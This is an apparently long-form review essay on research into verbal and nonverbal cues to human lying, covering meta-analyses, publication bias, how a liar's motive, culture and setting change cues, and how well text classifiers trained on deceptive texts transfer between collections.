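Courts already use related evidence. In Germany, psychologists may assess a disputed statement using 19 criteria, including the quantity of detail. Hauch describes a rape trial that ended in 2011, in which two experts concluded that the accuser's account probably did not come from real experience. According to press reports, one reason was that she described the alleged attack in less detail than other events. Comparing accounts by the same person avoids the problem that some people talk more than others,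 but it doesn't show how much detail a true account of the disputed event should contain. The court acquitted the defendant, and nobody established what had happened, so we can't tell whether the cue was accurate in this case.

*Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* reports that one checklist of verbal cues, Scientific Content Analysis, did not distinguish truths from lies at all.

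### Consistency

Whether an inconsistent story is a sign of lying, as many people think it is, depends on what the story is compared with. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* shows this by pooling 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants.

Liars contradicted themselves slightly more often within a single statement (an effect of 0.22, on a scale almost identical to d). This difference came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. When people told their story more than once, liars were as consistent as truth tellers (0.05). The data were almost ten times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. A suspect who changes his account between interviews has therefore given detectives very little reason to think he is lying.

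For groups of people who described the same event, the estimate was 0.39, too imprecise to show whether liars agree with each other less than truth-tellers do.

The exception was consistency with outside evidence, with an effect of 1.38. That is enough to pick the liar out of a pair about 84 times in 100, far better than any cue in DePaulo's table. The effect was largest when interviewers revealed their evidence late or gradually. For example, if a detective starts by telling a burglary suspect that a camera filmed him near the house, he can invent a reason for being there. If she waits, he may first say that he never left home, which the footage contradicts.

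This is a good way to catch some liars, but it is hardly a sign of lying in the person. It works because the detective knows something and the suspect doesn't realize it. It can't be used to check whether a guest liked the stew, because camera footage can't show what the guest thought of it.

### Small samples and selective publication

Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that many published cues may be much weaker than they look, or may not exist. He used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates many artificial studies with known true effects. The simulations indicate that small samples, few estimates per cue and a preference for publishing positive results could greatly inflate the apparent effects. Luke concludes that we can't tell from the existing literature whether any given cue is real or a false positive.

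To see how this could happen, suppose that lying has no effect on how often people shrug, and that many research teams each test 20 liars and 20 truth tellers. By chance, their estimates of d will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.32. An estimate has to be at least about 0.64 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Around one team in 40 will find significantly more shrugging among liars, and those teams will report an average effect of about 0.75.

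If journals publish all of those results and only a tenth of the others, the average published effect for a cue that doesn't exist will be about 0.14, which is higher than the median in DePaulo's review. Including more such studies in a meta-analysis would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

The median of 0.10 is also less informative than it appears, because it ignores the direction of each effect and so would be above zero even if every cue were useless. If researchers measure a useless cue in 200 people, half of them lying, they have an even chance of finding an effect of at least 0.095 in either direction. Studies that compare each person's lies with their own truths are more precise, but the combined samples for many of DePaulo's cues contain only a few hundred people.

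The cues in DePaulo's table fit Luke's worry rather well. The three largest effects come from three, seven and five estimates, while the four cues with the most estimates (apart from detail) all have effects near zero. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the effect of detail, which was −0.30 in 883 people, more than four times the typical chance error. Selective publication could still have exaggerated the effect.

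Luke's simulations show that bias could have produced such results, but not how much bias there was. One way to find out is to test old cues on new cases. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes such a test by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke, who had previously studied public appeals by people suspected of murder. In those cases, a combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language had predicted with 90% accuracy whether an appeal was truthful. The findings failed when she tried to apply them to new appeals.

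Other researchers think the older evidence understates the strength of cues because it concentrates on the wrong ones. Hauch pointed out in 2015 that DePaulo's database includes few studies of verbal content, and that the content cues in it did better than gestures or tone of voice. A later meta-analysis of children's statements found medium to large effects for almost all 19 criteria that German experts use. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, also consider content more useful than behaviour.

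This is a reasonable defence of verbal cues, but it doesn't fully answer Luke. The meta-analysis of children's statements included only published studies, so selective publication could have inflated its results. Hauch's analysis of computer-counted words included unpublished work, in 17 of its 44 data sets, and found mostly small effects. The two analyses measured different cues, so this difference doesn't prove that publication bias was the cause. Still, the largest effects reported for verbal content are among the least protected against that bias.

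### Are the judges or the cues at fault?

People are poor at distinguishing lies from truths. Across 206 studies, they classified an average of 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Hauch reports that they correctly classified 61% of truths and 48% of lies. Hartwig and Bond add that police officers and other presumed experts did no better than anyone else.

This could mean that judges look for the wrong things. In a survey of 58 countries, looking away was the most commonly mentioned sign of lying in 51, but DePaulo's results suggest it is useless. It could also mean that there is little for judges to find.

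Hartwig and Bond separated these explanations with a "lens model". It starts with two statistical formulas that use the same behaviours. One predicts who is lying, and the other predicts whom the judges will suspect. If the errors in the two formulas are unrelated, the judges' accuracy is the product of three correlations:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict judgments) × (how closely the two predictions match)

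Filling in the averages from the literature gives

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 implies that judges already give cues roughly the right relative weight. A perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Judges who also applied the cues with complete consistency would reach a maximum of 0.36. If lying were as predictable as the outcomes in lens-model studies of other subjects (0.80), judges would reach 0.47 with their current weighting and consistency.

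People believe that liars look away, yet they can still use the right cues, apparently because they don't judge lies the way they say they do. Eye contact correlated only weakly with actual judgments of deception (−0.15). Appearing competent had a much stronger correlation (−0.59), as did seeming ambivalent (0.49). Across 57 cues, those that made people seem more deceptive also tended to be more common in lies, with a correlation of 0.59.

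This argument relies on the match of 0.93, which Hartwig and Bond calculated from the other three numbers because they could not measure it in individual studies. If the errors in the two formulas are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the true value would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges would then have more room to improve, though weak cues would still be the larger problem.

The 0.36 figure is more relevant to whether a universal cue exists. Assuming bell curves and equal numbers of lies and truths, it corresponds to classifying about 65% of statements correctly. But it is an average over 59 samples, and the researchers fitted a separate formula to each, so a formula could give weight to pauses in one study and to detail in another. A single formula for all 59 could not beat the best formula for each sample and would probably do worse. The separate formulas also varied widely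 in how well they worked, with the middle half of the correlations between 0.24 and 0.65.

Training helps judges a little, as it should if they apply good cues inconsistently. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) found a small to medium improvement in accuracy across 30 studies (effect size 0.33), with larger gains when the training covered verbal content. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that people instructed to judge only how detailed a statement was distinguished lies from truths better than people who used whatever cues they liked. Knowledge alone seems to help less. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were better at recognising truths, but not lies.

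Hartwig and Bond recommend trying to increase the differences between liars and truth tellers instead of teaching people to spot the existing ones. A detective can increase the differences by holding back her evidence.

### What researchers believe

Luke, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *What have we learned about cues to deception?*, asked 50 active researchers which cues distinguish lies from truths, what changes the size or direction of those cues, and which explanations have the best support. The only point on which more than 80% of them agreed was that looking away, the field's most famous cue, is not generally a useful sign of lying.

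BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* reports that the experts disagreed about whether fidgeting, response time, and the consistency and fluency of accounts increase, decrease or stay the same when people lie. DePaulo's average of 0.02 for response time can't settle the dispute, because we would expect it if lying never affected how quickly people answer, but also if some lies slowed them down and others sped them up.

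## Human cues that change with the liar's aim

To find out whether lying slows some people down and speeds others up, researchers can split the studies into groups and average each group separately. DePaulo and colleagues did this for the cues measured in enough studies. They compared studies that gave people an incentive to be believed with studies that gave none. They also compared identity-related incentives with material ones, and lies about transgressions, such as theft, with other lies.

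They concluded that cues were more pronounced when people had an incentive, especially one that concerned their identity, and when the lie was about a transgression. That fits the results for pitch and tension, but some other cues changed sign, which is more dangerous for anyone who relies on them.

### With and without an incentive

Three cues differed between the studies with an incentive and those without:

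| Cue | d without incentive | d with incentive | Change (95% interval) | QB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of voice | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.89) | 18.6 |
| Eye contact | 0.09 | −0.15 | −0.24 (−0.40 to −0.08) | 9.0 |
| Filled pauses | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.05) | 6.5 |

QB tests whether two averages differ. It is the squared difference between them divided by the variance expected from sampling error alone. The intervals in the table are derived from it.

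Pitch is the clearest case. Without an incentive, liars' voices were no higher than those of truth tellers (the effect size was −0.02, effectively zero). With an incentive, the difference was large enough to pick the liar out of a pair about 66 times in 100. The overall average of 0.21, from 12 estimates, describes neither group. Pitch therefore becomes a cue when liars have an incentive, but it does not reverse direction.

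Spence, Villar and Arciuli (2012), in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, explain that anxiety is thought to tighten the vocal tract, which raises the voice in a way that is hard to control. Someone with nothing at stake has little to be anxious about, so their pitch may not rise when they lie. When the researchers asked 19 Italian speakers for true and false opinions on social issues, they found no difference in average pitch, although people took longer to start their false answers and spoke them more slowly. With so few speakers, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in pitch.

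Liars who had an incentive made slightly less eye contact than truth tellers, which suggests that the popular belief about shifty eyes is slightly right for them. The effect is tiny, enough to pick the liar out of a pair about 54 times in 100. Liars without an incentive made slightly more eye contact than truth tellers, but that effect is on the border of statistical significance, so the cue may be absent rather than reversed when nothing is at stake.

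### How two effects can average to zero

Filled pauses are sounds such as "um" and "er". Liars without an incentive produced slightly more of them than truth tellers, and liars with an incentive slightly fewer. The first group of studies carries about 59% of the statistical weight and the second about 41%, so the overall average is

0.59 × 0.09 + 0.41 × (−0.13) = 0.00

The split suggests that filled pauses are a sign of lying when a speaker has nothing at stake and a sign of honesty when the speaker has something at stake. The overall average hides this pattern and shows no link between filled pauses and lying.

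But the evidence for this reversal is weak. Neither effect differs significantly from zero, though the one with an incentive comes close. The two averages do seem to differ from each other, but that could be true without a reversal. Lying might affect filled pauses in only one of the two conditions, either increasing them when there is no incentive or reducing them when there is one.

The difference itself is also less certain than it looks, because filled pauses were one of 13 cues that DePaulo and colleagues tested for an effect of incentive. Even if incentives affected none of these cues, 13 independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false positive about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49).

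A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 13 tests, a difference passes only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.38% of the time. The figure is about 0.002% for pitch and 0.27% for eye contact, which both pass, and 1.1% for filled pauses, which fail. The correction is strict, so incentives may still affect filled pauses, but the evidence is too weak to treat them as an established case of a cue that reverses.

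Eye contact passes only narrowly. The review made similar comparisons for types of incentive and for transgressions. If we count those as part of the same search, eye contact no longer passes once the total reaches 19 tests.

A second problem is that QB assumes the studies within each group share one true effect. If the effects instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the studies divide evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the change in eye contact rises from 0.08 to about 0.11. Chance would then produce a change that large about 2.5% of the time, which no longer passes the correction. The change in pitch still passes, at about 0.08%. So the appearance of a cue holds up best under these checks, and the two apparent reversals are much less certain.

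### Identity and money

Some researchers tell participants that skill at lying reflects their competence or predicts success in their chosen profession. DePaulo and colleagues call these incentives identity-relevant, and contrast them with instrumental incentives such as money.

Liars with an identity-relevant incentive took longer to begin their answers than truth tellers did (d = 0.36), but with an instrumental incentive there was no difference (d = −0.01). Given one liar and one truth teller, guessing that the slower to answer is the liar would be right about 60% of the time in the first group and about 50% in the second. This may help to explain why experts disagree about response time, since researchers who mostly pay their participants would see a smaller effect than those who appeal to their pride.

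Differences in liars' aims may also help explain why reviews disagree. DePaulo's review gives an average of 0.02 for response time, but Spence and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis of 41 studies, by Sporer and Schwandt, put it at 0.177. Of the nine vocal cues in that analysis, only response time and pitch (0.268) were reliably linked to lying. Two reviews could reach different averages simply because they include different mixes of studies.

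One explanation for the slower answers is that people take more care over what they say when they feel their competence is being judged. But care could also make liars answer faster. Spence and colleagues mention studies in which liars answered more quickly than truth tellers, possibly because they believed a quick answer sounds more credible. If so, to predict the cue we need to know both what the liar wants and how the liar thinks an honest person sounds.

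This comparison comes closer to motive than the one between incentive and no incentive, since wanting to seem competent and wanting money are different aims. But participants in both groups were usually lying because a researcher had asked them to, and these aims only gave them a reason to succeed. If one job applicant exaggerates the size of her team to feel important and another does so for the salary, both have chosen to lie for those reasons, and it is not obvious that they would differ in the same way as the two groups did.

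Preparation can also make a cue change direction. Sporer and Schwandt found that liars spoke more slowly than truth tellers when they had little time to plan, and faster when they had prepared. This looks more like a reversal than anything in the incentive comparison. Preparation is separate from motive, but the two often go together in everyday life. A suspect may have had a week to rehearse his alibi, while a dinner guest has to praise the stew as soon as the cook asks. If the suspect speaks faster than an honest person and the guest more slowly, an observer could easily attribute the difference to their aims rather than to preparation.

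In a 2007 meta-analysis of head and body movements, Sporer and Schwandt found that only three of 11 behaviours were reliably linked to lying. Liars nodded less, moved their hands less, and moved their feet and legs less. Some of the other behaviours varied with the content of the lie, the liar's motivation and preparation, and whether the liar had permission to lie.

Hauch and colleagues found that word-based cues, as counted by computer, also varied with the type of event, how personally involved the speaker was, whether the topic was pleasant or unpleasant, how much the speaker and listener interacted, and motivation. The variation with motivation doesn't by itself show that any cue reversed, since an effect that grows from 0.1 to 0.3 depends on motivation just as much as one that changes from 0.1 to −0.1.

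### Lies about transgressions

When people lied about something they had done wrong, they seemed more tense than truth tellers (d = 0.51). When they lied about other things, they seemed barely more tense (0.09). DePaulo and colleagues also looked at speech disturbances other than "ah", such as stutters, repeated words and unfinished sentences. Liars had fewer of these than truth tellers when they lied about something they had done wrong (−0.24), but more when they lied about other things (0.17).

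In most studies of transgressions, the liars are guilty and the truth tellers are innocent, so the two groups differ in what they did as well as in whether they are lying about it. This makes it harder to attribute these figures to the difference between a frightened liar and a relaxed one, with tension appearing because the liar has something to hide and speech becoming smoother because the liar is monitoring every word.

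In the mock crime in *Nonverbal cues to deception*, the liars and truth-tellers differed in more than whether they lied. The researchers told 25 participants to take 200 yuan from a wallet, hide it on themselves and deny the theft to an interviewer in police uniform. The other 25 played poker with a man secretly working for the researchers, and later learned that money was missing from a wallet in the room. The liars had to claim that they had played too, relying on a written description of the game. So they had a theft to feel guilty about, were carrying the stolen money and had no memory of the event they described. Any of these could have changed their behavior.

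Suppose that lying raises tension by 0.09, whatever the lie is about, and that having stolen something raises it by another 0.42, whether or not the thief lies. Comparing guilty liars with innocent truth tellers would then give 0.51, the figure for transgressions, even though the effect of lying was still 0.09. The type of lie would appear to moderate the effect, but the extra tension would be a sign of guilt.

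A researcher could separate the effects of guilt and lying by adding guilty people who confess and innocent people who confess falsely to protect somebody else. If tension comes from guilt, the thief who confesses will be much tenser than the innocent person who takes the blame, and if it comes from lying, the reverse will be true. The distinction matters a great deal if a police officer uses tension to judge whether an innocent witness is lying, though it may seem academic when she only wants to find the thief.

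Even among lies about transgressions, the same cue can change in different directions. Liars in the mock crime touched their own face and body more often than truth tellers did, whereas DePaulo's average for lies about transgressions is −0.14, meaning that liars did this slightly less. *Nonverbal cues to deception* also cites one study in which criminal suspects blinked less while lying and another, on mental effort in interrogations, in which lying increased blinking. These differences could partly be chance, since the mock crime had 50 participants and the average effect in the review is small. But it would be unwise to assume that each cue has a single direction across all lies about transgressions.

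### Genuine and feigned smiles

The overall effect of 0.00 for smiling may hide a different kind of cancellation, between two behaviours that look alike.

Paul Ekman showed student nurses two films. They described a pleasant film of nature scenes honestly, but during a gruesome medical film they had to convince an interviewer that they were enjoying something just as pleasant. He told them that hiding their feelings was an important skill in nursing, which gave them an identity-relevant incentive. The total number of smiles did little to distinguish the honest interviews from the deceptive ones, but counting different types of smile separately worked better. In a genuine smile of enjoyment, the muscles around the eyes contract as well as those that raise the corners of the mouth, while a smile that masks another feeling shows traces of disgust or distress.

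In DePaulo's review, liars who were feigning enjoyment showed fewer genuine smiles than truth tellers (d = −0.70) and more feigned ones (d = 0.31). The first effect is larger than any of the review's overall effects for the cues discussed earlier. Each effect is based on only two estimates, so its exact size is unreliable.

Whether a liar feigns a smile depends on the liar's aim. A dinner guest who pretends to enjoy the evening has a reason to smile, so we might expect a feigned smile. A suspect who denies a burglary usually has no such reason, so looking for one would probably not help a detective.

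A lack of genuine smiles is also a doubtful sign of lying, even in the guest. It suggests that he isn't enjoying the stew, but a guest who honestly said he hated it would show few genuine smiles too. The liar gives himself away by claiming to enjoy himself while his face suggests otherwise, so an observer has to know what a person is claiming before using their smile to judge whether they are lying.

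### The trouble with comparing studies

All of the comparisons by incentive and transgression in DePaulo's review are weakened because studies were not randomly assigned to groups. A team that pays its participants may also choose more emotional topics, use longer interviews or record better sound than a team that doesn't, and any of these could produce the difference in cues.

For example, suppose that incentives have no effect on pitch, but that lying raises it by 0.6 when people talk about their feelings and not at all when they talk about their opinions. If every study with an incentive asked about feelings, and every study without one asked about opinions, the averages would be 0.6 and 0, which is almost exactly what the review found. Passing a Bonferroni correction would not rule this out, because the difference between the groups would be real even though incentives did not cause it.

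An incentive could also reverse a cue by changing only how honest people behave. Suppose that without an incentive, truth tellers say "um" 5.0 times a minute and liars say it 5.2 times. An incentive then makes the truth tellers nervous, and they say it 5.5 times, while the liars still say it 5.2 times. With a standard deviation of 2, the effect size goes from 0.10 to −0.15.

*Does second language decrease cyber deception?* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a study in which German speakers answered questions truthfully or falsely in German and in English. The difference in response time between lies and truths was smaller in English, mainly because the foreign language slowed down the truthful answers.

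Most importantly, these comparisons hardly vary the liar's motive. DePaulo's transgression category would include lies about a theft told to avoid prison, to protect a brother, or to impress a gang by claiming somebody else's crime.

### Experiments that vary the motive

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to tell the same lie for different reasons, with an honest comparison group for each. The closest attempts include the cheating experiments that Burgoon reviewed, in which people told some self-serving lies faster than the truth. These experiments suggest that a liar's aim can reverse a cue, but they concern response time, and the lies were simple false reports rather than stories told to a suspicious listener.

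More often, researchers compare self-serving and polite lies without measuring cues. In the first of Zhang and Wang's three online experiments, Chinese participants judged ten self-serving lies and ten polite ones. In one scenario, someone secretly flirting with another person denies it to their partner. In another, someone who dislikes the look of a friend's home cooking comments "So delicious!" under the photos. Reading the scenarios in English instead of Chinese made participants more accepting of the self-serving lies but not of the polite ones.

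That is evidence that motive affects how people judge lies, and perhaps their decision to tell one. It doesn't show whether the person who wrote "So delicious!" would give different cues from the unfaithful partner. The two scenarios also differ in much more than motive, since one involves a couple, a direct accusation and a serious betrayal. Zhang and Wang recognised that the backgrounds, beneficiaries and relationships varied, and in their other two experiments they compared a lie with the truth within the same story. This removed the differences between stories, but each of those experiments contained only one of the two motives, so neither compared the two directly.

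Their materials show how hard it is to sort lies by motive. One lie they classify as self-serving comes from someone who doesn't want to promote a friend's post, feels awkward about refusing, and blames a broken phone. The lie spares the liar some trouble and embarrassment, but it also spares the friend a blunt refusal, so many people would call it polite.

Lies with almost no motive are at the other extreme. In another study that Zhang and Wang describe, participants named pictures of animals either correctly or falsely, with nothing to gain from the false answers. Lying still took measurably more effort, as shown by longer response times and wider pupils. This is some of the better evidence for a cue that doesn't depend on the liar's aim, because fear, guilt and greed can hardly explain it. But saying "dog" at a picture of a cat because a researcher asked for a false answer is barely deception,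 and the extra effort may come from following an unusual instruction. The finding also doesn't show that lying would take extra effort for a guest who praises bad food out of habit.

Good experiments may be scarce partly because they need so many participants. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the effect of lying on eye contact differs between two motives, and expects a difference of 0.24, the same as between studies with and without an incentive. If she uses separate groups of liars and truth tellers for each motive, she would need about 540 people in each of the four groups, or around 2,200 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. She would need fewer if each person both lied and told the truth, but a study with 50 participants, like the mock crime, would have little chance of detecting the difference.

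### Motive as evidence

An observer can use motive more simply by asking whether the speaker has a reason to lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) set up an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive and also saw how people behaved distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly, compared with the usual 54% accuracy for people who judge behaviour alone.

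Suppose 90% of the people who would profit from a lie tell one, and only 10% of the others do. An observer who ignores behaviour and accuses exactly those who would profit will be right 90% of the time. An observer who relies on pitch, even at its most useful (d = 0.59), would classify only about 62% of statements correctly if half of them were lies.

This works only when liars and truth tellers have different incentives. Honest job applicants want to be hired too, and an innocent suspect wants to go home as much as a guilty one does. In those cases, knowing the motive doesn't help an observer identify the liars, so the observer must look for differences in how liars and truth tellers speak or behave.

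## Human cues across cultures, subjects and settings

How liars speak may depend on who they are, what they are lying about and where, even when they have the same reason to lie. For example, studies in Western countries have mostly found that liars say "I" less than truth tellers do, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie. Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017), in *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, point out that this explanation assumes liars mainly want to protect themselves. In a collectivist culture, where people tend to put their group first, a liar may care more about keeping family and friends out of the story, and so talk more about himself and less about them.

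### Pronouns in four ethnic groups

Taylor and colleagues recruited 320 people through community and religious centres in North West England, 80 from each of four groups: Black African, South Asian, White European and White British. Earlier research had ranked the corresponding regions in that order, from most to least collectivist. All participants except the White British group had immigrated to the UK.

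Each participant wrote a true account and a false one, in English, and gave both to a partner who tried to pick out the false one. Half described a real event from the past year and an invented one. The other half argued for an opinion they held strongly and then for the opposite view. The researchers promised £5 to anyone who fooled their partner and another £5 to that person's community centre, so that the reward would appeal to people whether they cared more about themselves or their group.

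When people invented an event, their pronoun use changed roughly as predicted. Compared with their true accounts, Black African participants used first-person pronouns the most when lying, and White British participants used them the least. Third-person pronouns such as "they" showed the opposite trend, though less clearly. When people argued for an opinion they didn't hold, neither type of pronoun showed a trend.

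Even for invented events, the trend is weak. The correlation between a participant's group and the change in first-person pronouns was only −0.15, so group accounts for about 2% of the variation. With events and opinions combined, the predicted pattern was significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the unexpected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

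Some police forces and military agencies use checklists that count "I" as a sign of honesty. Taylor and colleagues suggest that analysts should count "I" as a sign of lying in suspects from some cultures. This goes further than their evidence. They tested whether the change in pronouns differed between groups, but not whether the increase in any one group was larger than chance would produce. The same trend could appear if White British liars used "I" less and lying had no effect on anyone else's pronouns, in which case the cue would be absent in some cultures rather than reversed.

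The liars may also have had different aims. All the participants had the same instructions and reward, but Taylor and colleagues attribute the result to cultural differences in whom people try to protect when they lie. If they are right, culture affects the cue by changing the motive. They didn't ask participants whom they wanted to protect, so the explanation is still a guess.

Two other cues did not vary significantly between the groups. True accounts averaged 157 words and false ones 139, an effect size of −0.22, almost the same as the average of −0.24 in the meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues. People arguing for an opinion they didn't hold used more positive words and fewer negative ones than when they were sincere, the opposite of what researchers usually expect from liars. Taylor and colleagues suggest that participants may have chosen to sound positive.

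### The COLD framework

Markowitz, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*, give examples of a cue that reverses between settings. People who wrote false opinions about abortion used more negative emotion words than people who wrote sincere ones, while people who made fake emergency calls or wrote inaccurate online dating profiles used fewer than their honest counterparts. Each comparison is with honest people in the same setting, so differences in the emotional language that suits each setting don't by themselves explain the reversal.

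Their Contextual Organization of Language and Deception (COLD) framework lists features of context that should affect how liars speak. The original version has three:

- psychological dynamics, meaning what the liar thinks and feels
- pragmatic goals, meaning what the liar wants to achieve
- genre conventions, meaning how people normally speak or write in that setting

Markowitz and colleagues add individual differences such as personality, opportunities to lie, and the relationship between speaker and listener. Some of these mainly affect how often people lie or how readily others suspect them, which matters to an interviewer but doesn't necessarily change how a lie differs from a truth.

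The relationship between lying and statement length appears to reverse between settings. Markowitz and colleagues report that in Hauch's meta-analysis, liars used fewer words than truth tellers in interviews and face-to-face conversations, but more when they communicated by computer. The relationship was fairly stable across Taylor's four groups, but they all did the same writing task.

The framework is a useful list of things to check before applying a cue somewhere new, but it makes few predictions. If liars in a new study use more emotional words, we can attribute this to their feelings, and if they use fewer, to their goals or the conventions of the genre. Taylor's study is a better test of whether context matters, because the researchers said in advance which way each cue would change in each culture. Their prediction that the groups would differ on emotion was wrong.

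Other recent experiments also give a mixed picture. Deeb, Evans and Vrij (2023), in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, summarise a set of them:

- Adults who had to recommend a weak job candidate spoke in a more complex way than those who recommended a better one honestly, whereas children whom researchers had coached to hide a misdeed gave grammatically simpler reports than honest children.
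- In two experiments in the UK with people from individualistic and collectivistic cultures, culture affected what people said but lying did not.
- Italian participants included more complications in true stories than in outright lies, but not more than in lies embedded in a largely true story, which differs from earlier British findings.

Deeb and colleagues conclude that some verbal cues vary with context while others hold across certain contexts. That seems right, but holding across certain contexts is much weaker than being universal. The experiments also differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell whether complexity changed direction because of the speakers' age, the task or the reason for lying.

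### Leaving things out

Vrij and Leal (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, studied people who deceived by leaving something out, whereas the liars discussed so far mostly said something false. These "omission lies" are deception but not lies in the sense used here.

Vrij and Leal sent 145 participants to follow a man through a city. In a shopping centre, he met someone who gave him a package, which he later handed to someone else in a park. An interviewer then asked the participants what they had seen. One group told the whole truth, a second had to conceal the meeting in the park, and a third had to conceal both meetings and the visit to the shopping centre. The researchers compared only the parts of the story that all three groups could describe truthfully.

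The deceivers still gave more "common knowledge details", such as saying that the man walked towards the park, with an effect size of 1.12 for the smaller omission and 1.30 for the larger one. Five other measures, including the amount of detail and the number of complications, showed no reliable difference across the parts of the story that everyone could describe, taken together. That may be because those parts were short.

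Omissions affect common knowledge details in the same direction as fabricated stories, for which the meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues found effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.46. The effect may be larger for omissions, but no single experiment has compared the two forms, and the difference could come from the task. Vrij and Leal consider the verbal cues to omissions and fabrications broadly similar, and earlier omission experiments also found fewer complications in deceivers' accounts.

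This is some evidence that common knowledge details are a cue across forms of deception. But the cue can't be a sign that people are saying something they believe is false, because the deceivers believed everything in the passages that the researchers compared. Vrij and Leal expected the cue to come from a strategy of keeping the story simple. People who reported using that strategy did give more common knowledge details, but the deceivers didn't report using it more than the truth tellers did.

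Distrust of the interviewer might also explain the effect. The researchers told the deceivers that the interviewer could not be trusted and might be a double agent, but apparently did not warn the truth tellers. An honest person who distrusts an interviewer might keep to generalities too. Giving some truth tellers the same warning would show how much of the effect comes from distrust.

### Judging content instead of cues

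Since cues are weak and depend on context, the psychologist Timothy Levine argues for relying on content. Deeb and colleagues summarise his view as saying that interviewers should learn about the subject, because background knowledge helps them ask better questions and so make better judgments.

There is good evidence for this approach, since consistency with outside evidence was by far the best sign of lying discussed earlier. It can also work across cultures, because an interviewer can check a suspect's account against a camera recording regardless of how often the suspect says "I". The interviewer still needs to understand what the suspect meant.

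But facts about the world don't always reveal what a speaker believes. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for claims, including the true claim that camels store fat in their humps. Someone who believes camels store water there, but argues for fat because the task requires it, is being deceptive while saying something accurate. Checking the facts would clear that person and cast suspicion on someone who sincerely argued for water.

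### Training on one collection and testing on another

Text classifiers offer another way to test whether cues are universal. These programs learn from texts labelled truthful or deceptive, then label new ones. Because they can combine many features of the wording, they might find a common rule.

Researchers usually train and test a classifier on the same collection. They might divide 1,000 hotel reviews into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This shows whether the classifier works on new reviews of the same kind. To find out whether it has learned something general about deception, they can train it on hotel reviews and test it on court testimony.

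*UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) uses 14 English collections containing 164,085 texts, including product reviews, opinions, trial testimony, interviews and messages from online games in which players have to deceive each other. They trained the language model RoBERTa on one collection at a time and tested it on all 14. On 11 of the 14, it did best when the training texts came from the same collection. On the other three, the difference was negligible.

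They measured performance with the F1 score. If P is the share of flagged texts that are deceptive, and R is the share of deceptive texts that the classifier flags, then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Transfer worked better between similar collections. A classifier trained on one set of reviews scored 0.76 on another, and one trained on the second set scored 0.66 on the first.

These scores look better than they are. A program that called every text deceptive would have an R of 1 and a P equal to the share of texts that are deceptive. Half of the reviews are deceptive in the collection where the classifier scored 0.66, so this program would score 0.67 there. The comparison is uncertain for the score of 0.76 because Velutharambath and Klinger list 451 of that collection's 1,492 reviews as deceptive in one place and as truthful in another. If 451 are truthful, the program would score 0.82.

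The opposite problem occurs with the games Mafia and Diplomacy, where the classifiers scored 0 but had accuracies of 77% and 95%. Those accuracies match the shares of truthful texts in the two collections, so the classifiers probably labelled every text truthful. They failed to learn from unbalanced data, so their results don't show whether the lies in those games contained any cues.

Velutharambath and Klinger also found that none of the individual wording features they examined was consistently linked to deception across the collections. In eight of the 14 collections, the word "I" was more common in deceptive texts, contrary to what they expected from earlier research. They suggest that cues may depend on the liar's goal and the stakes. That is plausible, but the collections differ in too many other ways for the results to show it.

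### Did the classifiers learn about lying?

A classifier might fail on a new collection of texts because it has learned the topic of the old one. For example, if the deceptive texts in one collection mention swimming pools more often than the truthful ones, the classifier may treat "pool" as a sign of lying, which would be useless for detecting lies in courtroom testimony.

The 2025 study by Velutharambath and colleagues helps show how much of the problem comes from topic. They trained and tested each classifier on a single collection but held out some topics for the final test. The table gives the accuracy of their fine-tuned language models on topics included in training and on new ones. Guessing would give about 50%.

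| Collection | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on five moral and political issues | 83% | 78% |
| Opinions on abortion and the death penalty, and feelings about a friend | 70% | 62% |
| Plans for the coming week | 70% | 70% |
| Single sentences on any subject | 67% | 72% |
| Arguments about factual claims, in English | 48% | 53% |
| Arguments about factual claims, in German | 46% | 55% |

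Changing the topic lowered scores by five to eight points in the two collections of opinions but did not lower them in the next two. Topic is therefore part of the problem, but these classifiers had mostly learned something else. In the first collection, people wrote longer texts and used "I" more when they were sincere. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that such patterns are by-products of how researchers collected the data. But if people write less when they have to defend a view they reject, that is still an effect of insincerity, even if it appears only when nothing is at stake.

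Other patterns have nothing to do with lying. In one well-known collection of hotel reviews, the truthful reviews came from travel websites, while researchers paid people to write the deceptive ones. A classifier could therefore do well by distinguishing guests from paid writers. In the Mafia collection, the label depends on the player's assigned role, so everything a deceptive player wrote counts as deceptive, including true statements.

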